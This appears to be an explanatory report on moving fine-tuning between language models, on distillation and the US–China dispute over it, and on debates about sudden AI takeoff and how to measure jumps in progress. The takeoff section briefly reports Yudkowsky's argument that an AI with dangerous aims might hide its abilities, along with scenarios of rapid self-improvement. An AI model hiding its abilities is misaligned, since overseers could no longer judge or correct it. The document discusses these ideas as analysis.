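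A year later, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same arithmetic in *Chat Vector* to transfer a whole stage of post-training. They continued Llama 2's pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and its base model. The resulting model could hold a conversation in Chinese. GPT-4 rated its answers 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples. On another Chinese model, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, at 7.58 compared with 7.07. Combining the two methods scored higher than either alone on both models.

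### Carrying fine-tuning to a new version

Developers often release new base models, and each one normally needs its own post-training. Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to skip that step in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3 base model from those of Llama 3 Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The table gives scores for the 70-billion-weight versions.

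| Test | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base plus the difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise that the combined model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance, but the old Llama 3 Instruct had already reached 95%. The arithmetic transferred almost all of the old post-training, and the newer base model added nothing on average. The combined model falls furthest short in mathematics, where Llama 3.1 Instruct is far ahead of its predecessor.

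The method is more useful when the target has something the source lacks. In another test, Cao and colleagues continued Llama 3.1's pretraining on a subject it had never seen and then added the difference. The combined model kept most of its general skills and correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions on the subject, while Llama 3.1 Instruct answered none correctly. Mixing two improvements was less successful. Giving a medical model half of the medical difference and half of the general one, instead of the medical difference alone, raised its mathematics score from 24.4 to 40.8 but lowered its anatomy score from 84.4 to 75.6.

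An improvement can also be moved from a newer model to an older one. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added Llama 3.1's post-training to the older Llama 3.0 base model with 8 billion weights. The base model's MATH score rose from 17.3% to 44.7%, above the 28.8% of Llama 3.0's own Instruct version.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on single languages and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. This raised Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish multiple-choice exam from 27.7% to 43.2%. Its score in Sinhala fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

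The largest gain came from transferring long reasoning. NVIDIA had built the reasoning model Nemotron-Nano from Llama 3.1 Instruct. In *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) added the difference between those two models' weights to Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI had separately fine-tuned from the same Llama base. Tulu's average on six hard reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, rose from 29.3% to 63.3% without further training, compared with 69.7% for Nemotron-Nano. This would help Tulu's owner catch up considerably, but someone who only wanted the reasoning could have downloaded Nemotron-Nano.

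Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, found a much smaller gain in a similar experiment. They isolated the effect of reinforcement learning on GSM8K school mathematics and added it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised the model's GSM8K score from 55.3% to 58.9%. The score reached 60.3% when they also told the model to think step by step, but they didn't report the original model's score with that instruction. They ran each test only once.

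### Why the models usually have to be related

Zbeeb and colleagues list three conditions for adding a difference. The models need the same architecture, so that every number in one has a counterpart in the other, and the same tokenizer, which splits text into numbered tokens. They should ideally also descend from the same pretrained model.

A network with two internal units shows why shared ancestry matters when moving a fine-tuning change between models. Unit 1 passes on the input *x*, unit 2 passes on *y*, and the network multiplies them by 2 and 3, so its output is 2*x* + 3*y*. Fine-tuning raises the first multiplier from 2 to 5. A second network, trained separately, computes the same output with its units in the opposite order, so its first multiplier is the 3 that applies to *y*. The networks have the same shape, so the +3 change can be added to the second network's first multiplier,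 but there it affects *y* instead of *x*, and the output becomes 2*x* + 6*y* instead of 5*x* + 3*y*.

One remedy is to match up the two models' units first and reorder the difference to fit. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this for the type of network that language models use, in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*. Horoi and colleagues did something similar before moving the reasoning to Tulu, but it raised the average only from 63.3% to 64.4%, probably because the two models share an ancestor and their units were already mostly aligned.

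An improvement can't always be moved between two models, even if they share a common ancestor. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots of OLMo 2 from a single pretraining run. The first three come from general pretraining, and the last two from a later stage with more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 maths examples, then added the resulting weight changes to the other snapshots. The table shows GSM8K scores.

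| Snapshot | Before fine-tuning | With snapshot 1's difference | With snapshot 4's difference | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | – | 11.8 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | 18.0 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 22.6 | 60.4 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | – | 75.7 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 77.1 | 75.5 |

Snapshot 5 performed slightly better with the weight difference from fine-tuning a neighbouring snapshot than with its own fine-tuning, but the difference from snapshot 1 ruined its performance. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when a straight line between the two models' weights passes only through models that also work well. Anyone planning a transfer can check this in advance by blending the two base models in various proportions and testing the blends.

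Moving an improvement between models of different sizes is harder still, because their weight grids have different dimensions. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) tried this with image-recognition models. Padding the smaller model's weight difference with zeros to fit the larger model did not help. The larger model averaged 58.5% on eight tasks, compared with 58.8% before. They then ran the same pictures through both models, found the rotation that best lined up their internal activity, and applied it to the difference. This raised the average to 66.6%, a gain about a quarter as large as that from fine-tuning the larger model directly (90.4%).

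In October 2026 the group stopped trying to move the weight changes at all. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, measured how fine-tuning had changed the source model's internal activity and translated that into a desired change *D* in the target's activity. They then solved for the weight change Δ*W* that makes this quantity smallest:

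‖*H*Δ*W* − *D*‖² + λ‖Δ*W*‖²

*H* is the activity entering the adjusted part of the target, and λ discourages large changes. The calculation took less than a minute and raised a larger image model from 73.9% to 84.5%, about half the gain from direct fine-tuning. The model improved from 67.7% to 90.9% on house numbers but only from 73.6% to 73.8% on scenes.

*RAST* (2025) avoids the problem of mismatched weights by adjusting a language model's output. At each token, it calculates how much reinforcement learning changed a small model's scores for the possible next tokens, then adds that change to a larger model's scores. This works better the more closely the change resembles the one that the same training would have made in the large model. The user has to run two versions of the small model, from before and after its training, alongside the large one.

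### Repeating the recipe

Someone with the data and the method can repeat the training on a different model, even an unrelated one, if they can pay for it. The result depends on what the new model can already do. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the same maths examples added 32 points to the earliest OLMo snapshot and only 10 to the latest. The later snapshots had already seen specialised material in pretraining, so they probably had less to learn from the examples, but they still finished about 30 points ahead of the earliest one.

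A recipe can also do little for a new model because that model is too weak, as with Qwen3-1.7B and the older Qwen1.5. It may also fail to transfer because it relies on a behaviour specific to one model family, as training with random rewards did with Qwen's maths model.

Lin and colleagues also combined the two approaches by adding a difference and then fine-tuning. Snapshot 1's difference had damaged snapshot 5, leaving it at 19.6%, but fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6%, three points above direct fine-tuning. The comparison slightly favors the combined model, which benefited from two rounds of fine-tuning instead of one.

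### Distillation and the R1 models

Distillation needs only the stronger model's answers, so the two models can differ in size, architecture and base model. DeepSeek released the best-known example with R1 in January 2025. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions that R1 had helped to write. The last row of the table shows a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's solutions.

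| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
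| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-weight Qwen improved much more from copying R1's solutions than from over 10,000 steps of its own trial and error. But much of the improvement was in mathematics, especially for the smallest models. The 1.5-billion-weight model scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on the GPQA science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing gets 25%. A model that small can imitate a way of working through problems, but it can't store all the information that R1 does.

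### The dispute over American models

DeepSeek published R1's weights and allowed others to distil it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used resellers to hide their locations.

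According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also say Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1 and so can't have contributed to it.

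China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times. The ministry also said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

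Distillation is common. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and the Stanford team behind Alpaca trained it on an OpenAI model's answers. The disagreements are over permission and how much of their progress Chinese companies owe to distillation. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views appear in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026.

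Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, took a position close to the second view in April, before the advisory came out. Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and was on OpenAI's board until 2023. She said distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but several other factors matter at least as much, including their own innovations and other ways of obtaining secrets. She added that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't be used to steal a whole model.

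The quantities mostly support Toner's view. She cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That is 20 times the number of examples in R1's distillation set, so it could make a big difference to post-training. But even 100 billion tokens of output from American models would be less than 1% of what K2-Horizon's makers used for the main part of its pretraining, so a company still has to build a strong base model before distillation can help it much.

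Distillation is difficult to block because answers remain useful after the provider closes the distiller's account. The Straits Times reports that in 2024, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 Chinese and English training examples for a Qwen model. Anyone with that dataset can use it without contacting OpenAI. The agencies recommend that providers secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. Toner warns that measures against distillation are also likely to affect legitimate customers.

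### Can the receiver overtake the source?

A weight difference can make the receiving model slightly better than the source model if the receiver started from a better base. OLMo's snapshot 5 scored 77.1% with snapshot 4's weight difference, while snapshot 4 itself scored 75.7% after fine-tuning. Tulu also scored higher than Nemotron-Nano on AIME, 61.2% to 58.4%, but the gap could be due to chance, and Tulu's overall average was lower. Weight differences are the hardest kind of upgrade to move between models. A spy who copied only the changes from a closed lab's latest fine-tuning would gain little by adding them to Kimi K3, because it has a different design and history.

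Distillation is the most portable method because it works across companies and architectures, but the student usually ends up weaker than its teacher, as all six R1 students did. NVIDIA needed large-scale reinforcement learning to get a student past its teacher. A developer can also distill from several teachers and take the best from each, which the US agencies say the Chinese companies try to do. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, that model is a partial example, since it beat Claude Fable 5 at web research but trailed it on difficult software engineering. Moonshot's own training could equally explain that result.

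Only a recipe can take the receiver far beyond the source, because the result depends mainly on the model the recipe is applied to. A university team could discover a method on a small open-weight model, and a leading lab could apply it the next month to the world's strongest base model. A copied recipe could therefore cause a frontier jump as well as a catch-up jump, provided the lab hasn't already found something similar and the gain carries over to a much larger model.

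## Could one compact discovery produce a far more general AI?

The fine-tuning recipes that researchers have published so far improve some skills far more than others. Some people expect a much bigger discovery, a method perhaps short enough to fit in one paper that would let a machine learn almost anything a person can. The case for it has four premises:

1. General intelligence depends mainly on a small core method that nobody has found yet.
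2. A system with only part of the method does little that existing AI can't do better.
3. A system with the whole method can learn almost any subject by itself, so it gains ability in many fields at once.
4. The hardware it needs already exists.

If all four are true, the first complete system would suddenly advance the frontier in many fields at once. A small core method alone would not be enough, because even a simple idea can take years of gradual work to get right.

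### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated on a blog whether one compact discovery could produce a far more general AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises that debate and a later one.

Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built something like a human mind, extra hardware and the AI's own work on its design would quickly take it far past human level. This might take from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. He later pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than ours would live through the time from Socrates to Alan Turing in about 21 hours, and he saw no reason it should need as long as human engineers to design the next generation of chips.

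Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry did, through many inventions by many people. He thought a capable mind consists mostly of a huge stock of facts, skills and special-purpose tricks that no single technique can supply. Single innovations rarely account for much of a field's progress, and rivals soon copy or buy the ones that do.

The two men were in effect using different rules for how a mind's capability depends on its parts. Suppose a general AI needs 20 parts. The table shows how capable an incomplete system would be, as a percentage of the complete one, under three invented rules. In the last column, developers can work around a missing part, but each workaround halves the system's capability.

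| Parts in place | Each part adds a little | Every part is essential | Workarounds are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 85 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 18 | 90 | 0 | 25 |
| 19 | 95 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hanson's view is close to the first rule and Yudkowsky's to the second. With workarounds, the last part still doubles the system's ability, but people would already have been using a system half as good.

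### Do worse versions come first?

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that when many people want something, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first, because that is easier. It adds that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would itself transform the world.

Christiano, an AI researcher, turned this into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. Under this forecast, growth would have to average about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100% in one. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

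Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 online exchange that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability or the impact. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also doubted that economic growth would give any warning, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market for years and an AI with dangerous aims might hide its abilities. Those are good reasons not to rely on growth figures, but they don't show that the underlying ability would jump.

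His comparison with nuclear weapons addresses that more directly. In a chain reaction, each split atom causes an average of *k* others to split. If *k* is below 1, a single split leads to this many in total:

1 / (1 − *k*)

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. A small, smooth change in the materials can therefore have an enormous effect.

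The same example shows that a threshold can be predicted. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added layers and predicted which layer would start the reaction. Fermi knew from theory what to measure. The comparison shows that a threshold is possible, but nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence for working out whether AI has one or how close it is.

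People who followed the exchange argued about steam engines instead. Yudkowsky sees an incomplete AI roughly as a locomotive with a missing piston, which moves only as fast as people can push it. But the first steam engines were inefficient pumps that were still worth buying, and engineers improved them for decades before one could move its own weight. An engine design can be incomplete in the sense of being crude and still be useful.

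### What does human evolution show?

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden gain in breadth is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Alexander explains that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. Evolution had selected human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains could also design nuclear power stations.

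The change took about seven million years, which is short by evolutionary standards. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period were scaled down to the length of AI's history since 1955, the change would take about a year.

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. A chimpanzee gains little from a talent for either, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful abilities and will adopt any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Sales soar overnight when it finally sets one up, but few companies would make that mistake.

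Katja Grace made a similar point in her 2018 review of arguments for sudden AI progress. Evolution selected for surviving and reproducing, and it isn't obvious that early humans were suddenly much better at this than their relatives.

Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee's brain still produced something far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for. He is right that this makes a compact source of broad ability more plausible. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies looking for such a change would find it all at once. After the exchange, Alexander thought the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight.

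A Stone Age baby raised in a modern family would probably become an ordinary modern adult, so most of the difference between a hunter-gatherer and an engineer comes from learning. That fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content, but it also fits the idea of a core method, since people created and learned all that content with an unchanged brain design.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is a more recent version of the argument. Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI, believes that language models will never become generally intelligent, but that brain-like AI will, and very suddenly.

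His evidence for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which people use to see, talk, move and do science. It has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and he thinks they all learn in much the same way. The instructions for growing a brain also have to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it would fill about 750 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of K2-Horizon's weight file.

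The genome is more like a training program than a set of weights, because an adult brain also contains decades of learning. The genome's small size is good evidence that a compact recipe for general intelligence exists, but no evidence that people will find one soon, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

A person can get better at operating a new remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects a complete AI to learn new jobs in the same way, without a separate development project for each one.

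He thinks getting from the first impressive version to one far better than humans at nearly everything would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He reads AI 2027 as assuming millions. This step might take two years at most, or happen within a single training run. It would not depend on AI improving itself, because by the time the system was good at AI research, it would be good at everything else too.

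Byrnes expects so little warning because of how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early on. A brain-like AI would have to work things out from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. For most of its development it would be worse than a language model, so it would get little attention. Once it could understand the world well enough to compete, it would already have most of what it needed to pass human level.

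One objection is that somebody should have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes admits that discoveries rarely come much later than they could have, but gives a few examples that did, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. In an earlier review, Grace considered whether intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm, and noted that few of the many simple things people have invented caused large jumps. There needs to be a reason, then, to think intelligence is an exception. Byrnes's reason is the brain, but it is better evidence that the method is simple than that it would arrive suddenly.

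The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the jump would be so sudden in a reply to the post. He pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet today's models took many years to develop. He argued that developers would build weaker versions of a brain-like AI first, and that they could combine these with language models and use a huge computer to make up for an inefficient method. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody with a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman AI on a gaming computer.

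Another reader argued that evolution works through small, useful changes, so each of the brain's innovations, perhaps 20 of them, must have helped on its own. A third reader replied that engineers also developed the steam engine in small steps, but that someone copying a finished engine piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that a half-finished brain-like AI might work, but not well enough to do anything language models couldn't.

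Greenblatt's point about combining methods seems stronger. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a student who repeats whatever the teacher says learns less than one who asks what it means. But developers already combine imitation with trial and error successfully. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, learned by trial and error only after its base model had been trained to imitate trillions of tokens of text.

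### How much computing power would it need?

Byrnes guesses that someone could train a human-level AI from scratch on one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computation used for the leading language models of 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 run, this would take roughly 17,000 GPU hours and cost about $34,000. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one.

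Jacob Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years, which is 5 to 500 times Byrnes's figure. Artificial networks trained with that much computation already have much of human intelligence, so Cannell doubts that the brain uses a method that needs vastly less computation than theirs. He expects general AI to need about as much training computation as GPT-4.

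He also estimates that a brain moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes of data over the same period. A good gaming GPU, which can read about two trillion bytes a second from its memory, would take almost 1,600 years to reach even the lower figure.

This would rule out Byrnes's estimate if an AI had to reproduce every signal in the brain. Byrnes thinks it only has to produce the same results, which might take far fewer steps. He also says that nobody knows how the cortex works, so his estimate is hard to check.

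A comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, Cannell's follow-up, takes a position in between. It suggests that better software might make AI about a hundred times more efficient within 6 to 12 months, before hardware became the limit. For ordinary progress, Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes roughly three and a half to four and a half years, so getting it within a year would be a frontier jump of at least two and a half years.

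Past improvements also suggest that large companies would benefit most from a new method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many methods that made pretraining more efficient gave larger gains at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3's most effective innovations. A small group testing such a method on a few GPUs might not see how good it was. Byrnes answers that this pattern comes from language models' need for huge amounts of data and computation, and that a brain-like AI would not share it.

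Even if a brain-like AI starts small, it might need much more computation to pass the best humans. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaZero's progress at Go that going from a skilled player to one far better than any human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Multiplying Byrnes's figure by 300 would still give less than a third of the computation used to train GPT-4, which many companies could afford.

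For AI in general, Greenblatt expects slower returns near the top of the human range. At the rate he gives, the same gain in capability would take about 38,000 times as much computation. Starting from Byrnes's figure, that would be nearly 40 GPT-4 training runs, which is more than a small group could carry out.

### A brain as a file

A brain emulation would be the clearest example of a copyable file that is as general as a human mind. It is a simulation of one person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Researchers would have to scan the brain, learn how each type of cell behaves, and run the simulation on a large enough computer. The file would include everything the person had learned, so a copy of an engineer could start work at once.

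A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 64 times the size of Kimi K3's weights. Copying that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over nine days. An accurate emulation might need many more bytes per synapse.

Emulation avoids the dispute over a core method, since its makers would have to understand brain cells but not intelligence. A wrong model of one important cell type might leave the simulated brain unable to think, which fits the idea that a missing part can ruin the whole. But the makers would practise on smaller brains first, so observers would have some warning. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map is only one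 part of an emulation.

Hanson argued against sudden jumps, but he expected the first human-level AIs to be brain emulations. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he imagined an economy of copied minds that doubles every month or so. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one project could leave everyone else behind than about how fast the world might change.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that human-level AI would arrive more abruptly if the last obstacle was software rather than hardware. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first such system will be slow and extremely expensive, and will spread as computers get cheaper. But computers will keep getting cheaper while the software is still missing, so if software comes last, the owner of the first working system could immediately run many copies, or run one much faster than a human brain.

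Suppose the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, and the software arrives *t* years after the budget first covers one copy. The owner can then run this many copies:

2^(*t*/2)

A 10-year wait gives 32 copies and a 20-year wait gives 1,024, so a software problem that delays human-level AI could make its arrival more sudden.

The same applies to any compact method that runs on existing hardware. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need so little computing power that the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. The developer would still have to buy, rent or steal those chips from whoever was already using them. A company that owned large data centres could switch to the new method much faster than a small group could, so it would gain the most in the first weeks even if it hadn't made the discovery.

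### How each side reads language models

Language models support the idea that a simple method can produce broad ability. They are much closer to feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, which Hanson dismissed in 2008 as a fantasy about how to produce human-level intelligence, than to a collection of hand-built tricks. Yudkowsky was therefore closer to the truth about the method. But language models also need trillions of words of human writing, which is the kind of accumulated content Hanson thought a mind would need, so he was closer to the truth about where the knowledge would come from.

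Language models count against the idea that incomplete systems do very little, because each generation had serious gaps and was still more useful than the last, as Christiano would have predicted. Yudkowsky responded in 2021 that systems such as GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". In his view, they had learned a great many shallow patterns, and a deeper kind of intelligence could still arrive separately. Byrnes agrees that language models improved gradually, but he attributes this to imitation and expects no such gradual rise from the brain-like AI he has in mind.

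The evidence is mixed on whether one missing piece can improve many abilities at once. The arithmetic puzzles that improved a Qwen model's science score show that a small addition can help in other fields when the model already has most of the knowledge. But the gains were much smaller than those Byrnes or Yudkowsky have in mind.

Spending on language models has also made hardware more plentiful, which strengthens Shulman and Sandberg's argument. If somebody found a better method, the data centres built for today's models could run it immediately.

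Nobody knows when that might be. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes a rough estimate from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least another *r* years is:

*a* / (*a* + *r*)

Transformers, the design behind language models, are about nine years old. By the rule Alexander uses, that age implies a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, the rule gives a 25% chance within five years. It uses no information about current research, so it is only a starting point. A new paradigm also might not bring a sudden jump. By Byrnes's own dates, GPT-4 came five years after the first large language models in 2018.

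Language models might find their own successor, but in 2025 Byrnes predicted that they would remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine.

Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if language models found the new method, because the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous. But the jump in capability would be smaller, since language models good enough to make the discovery would already have raised the frontier.

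## How is a sudden jump told apart from a fast trend?

Suppose the record on some test rises by 2 points a year, from 10 to 12 to 14, and the next year's best model scores 24. If the records in the following two years are 26 and 28, the 24 was a one-off jump and progress has returned to its old pace. If they are 34 and 44, the 24 was the first year of a faster trend. Nobody can tell which it is on the day the model comes out. People can only estimate how far the model lies above the old trend, and their estimate depends on how they draw the trend and what the scores mean.

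### Years of progress at the old rate

To find out how common jumps are, AI Impacts looked for them in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge lengths to book production. For each new record, the researchers calculated:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / old yearly rate − years since the last value

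In their example, the last value was 600 units five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate.

The researchers counted every jump that put progress more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and called a jump large if it was more than a hundred years ahead. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new value a real surprise. They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 20 were robust. Fourteen were both, and these 14 came from ten events. One of those events was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive.

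Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust jump. This share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people thought had jumped. Neither of the survey's two AI trends had a jump of even ten years' progress. These trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. The neural network AlexNet won that contest in 2012, which persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning.

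The number of jumps counted depends heavily on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The researchers normally assumed a straight line or steady exponential growth. On that basis, the Royal Navy's largest warships made 11 jumps in tonnage, and the SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But warship growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets ever steeper and would reach infinity at a fixed date. Measured against a hyperbola, the navy's jumps all disappear and the Great Eastern is only 11 or 13 years ahead. A different trend can also add jumps. Land speed records show no ten-year jumps against a single straight line, but four against a series of separate lines.

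The choice of what to measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of a short message 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar. Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose. Six trends are a small sample, but the difference is a reason to be wary of a jump that shows up on only one narrow test.

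Some jumps also start a faster trend. In 1987 a new material raised the highest temperature at which anything superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and then began rising by 5.7. In such cases, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising result and starts a new one after two in a row, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

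### Putting AI models on one scale

A single AI benchmark measures long trends poorly because it is useful only over a short range of ability. At first every model scores close to zero, and a year or two later they all score close to 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online post, points out that a test with a thousand equally hard questions is very sensitive to ability near that level of difficulty and almost useless elsewhere.

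The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method in a study that Google DeepMind paid for. It rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

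On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 88% is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. A model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart.

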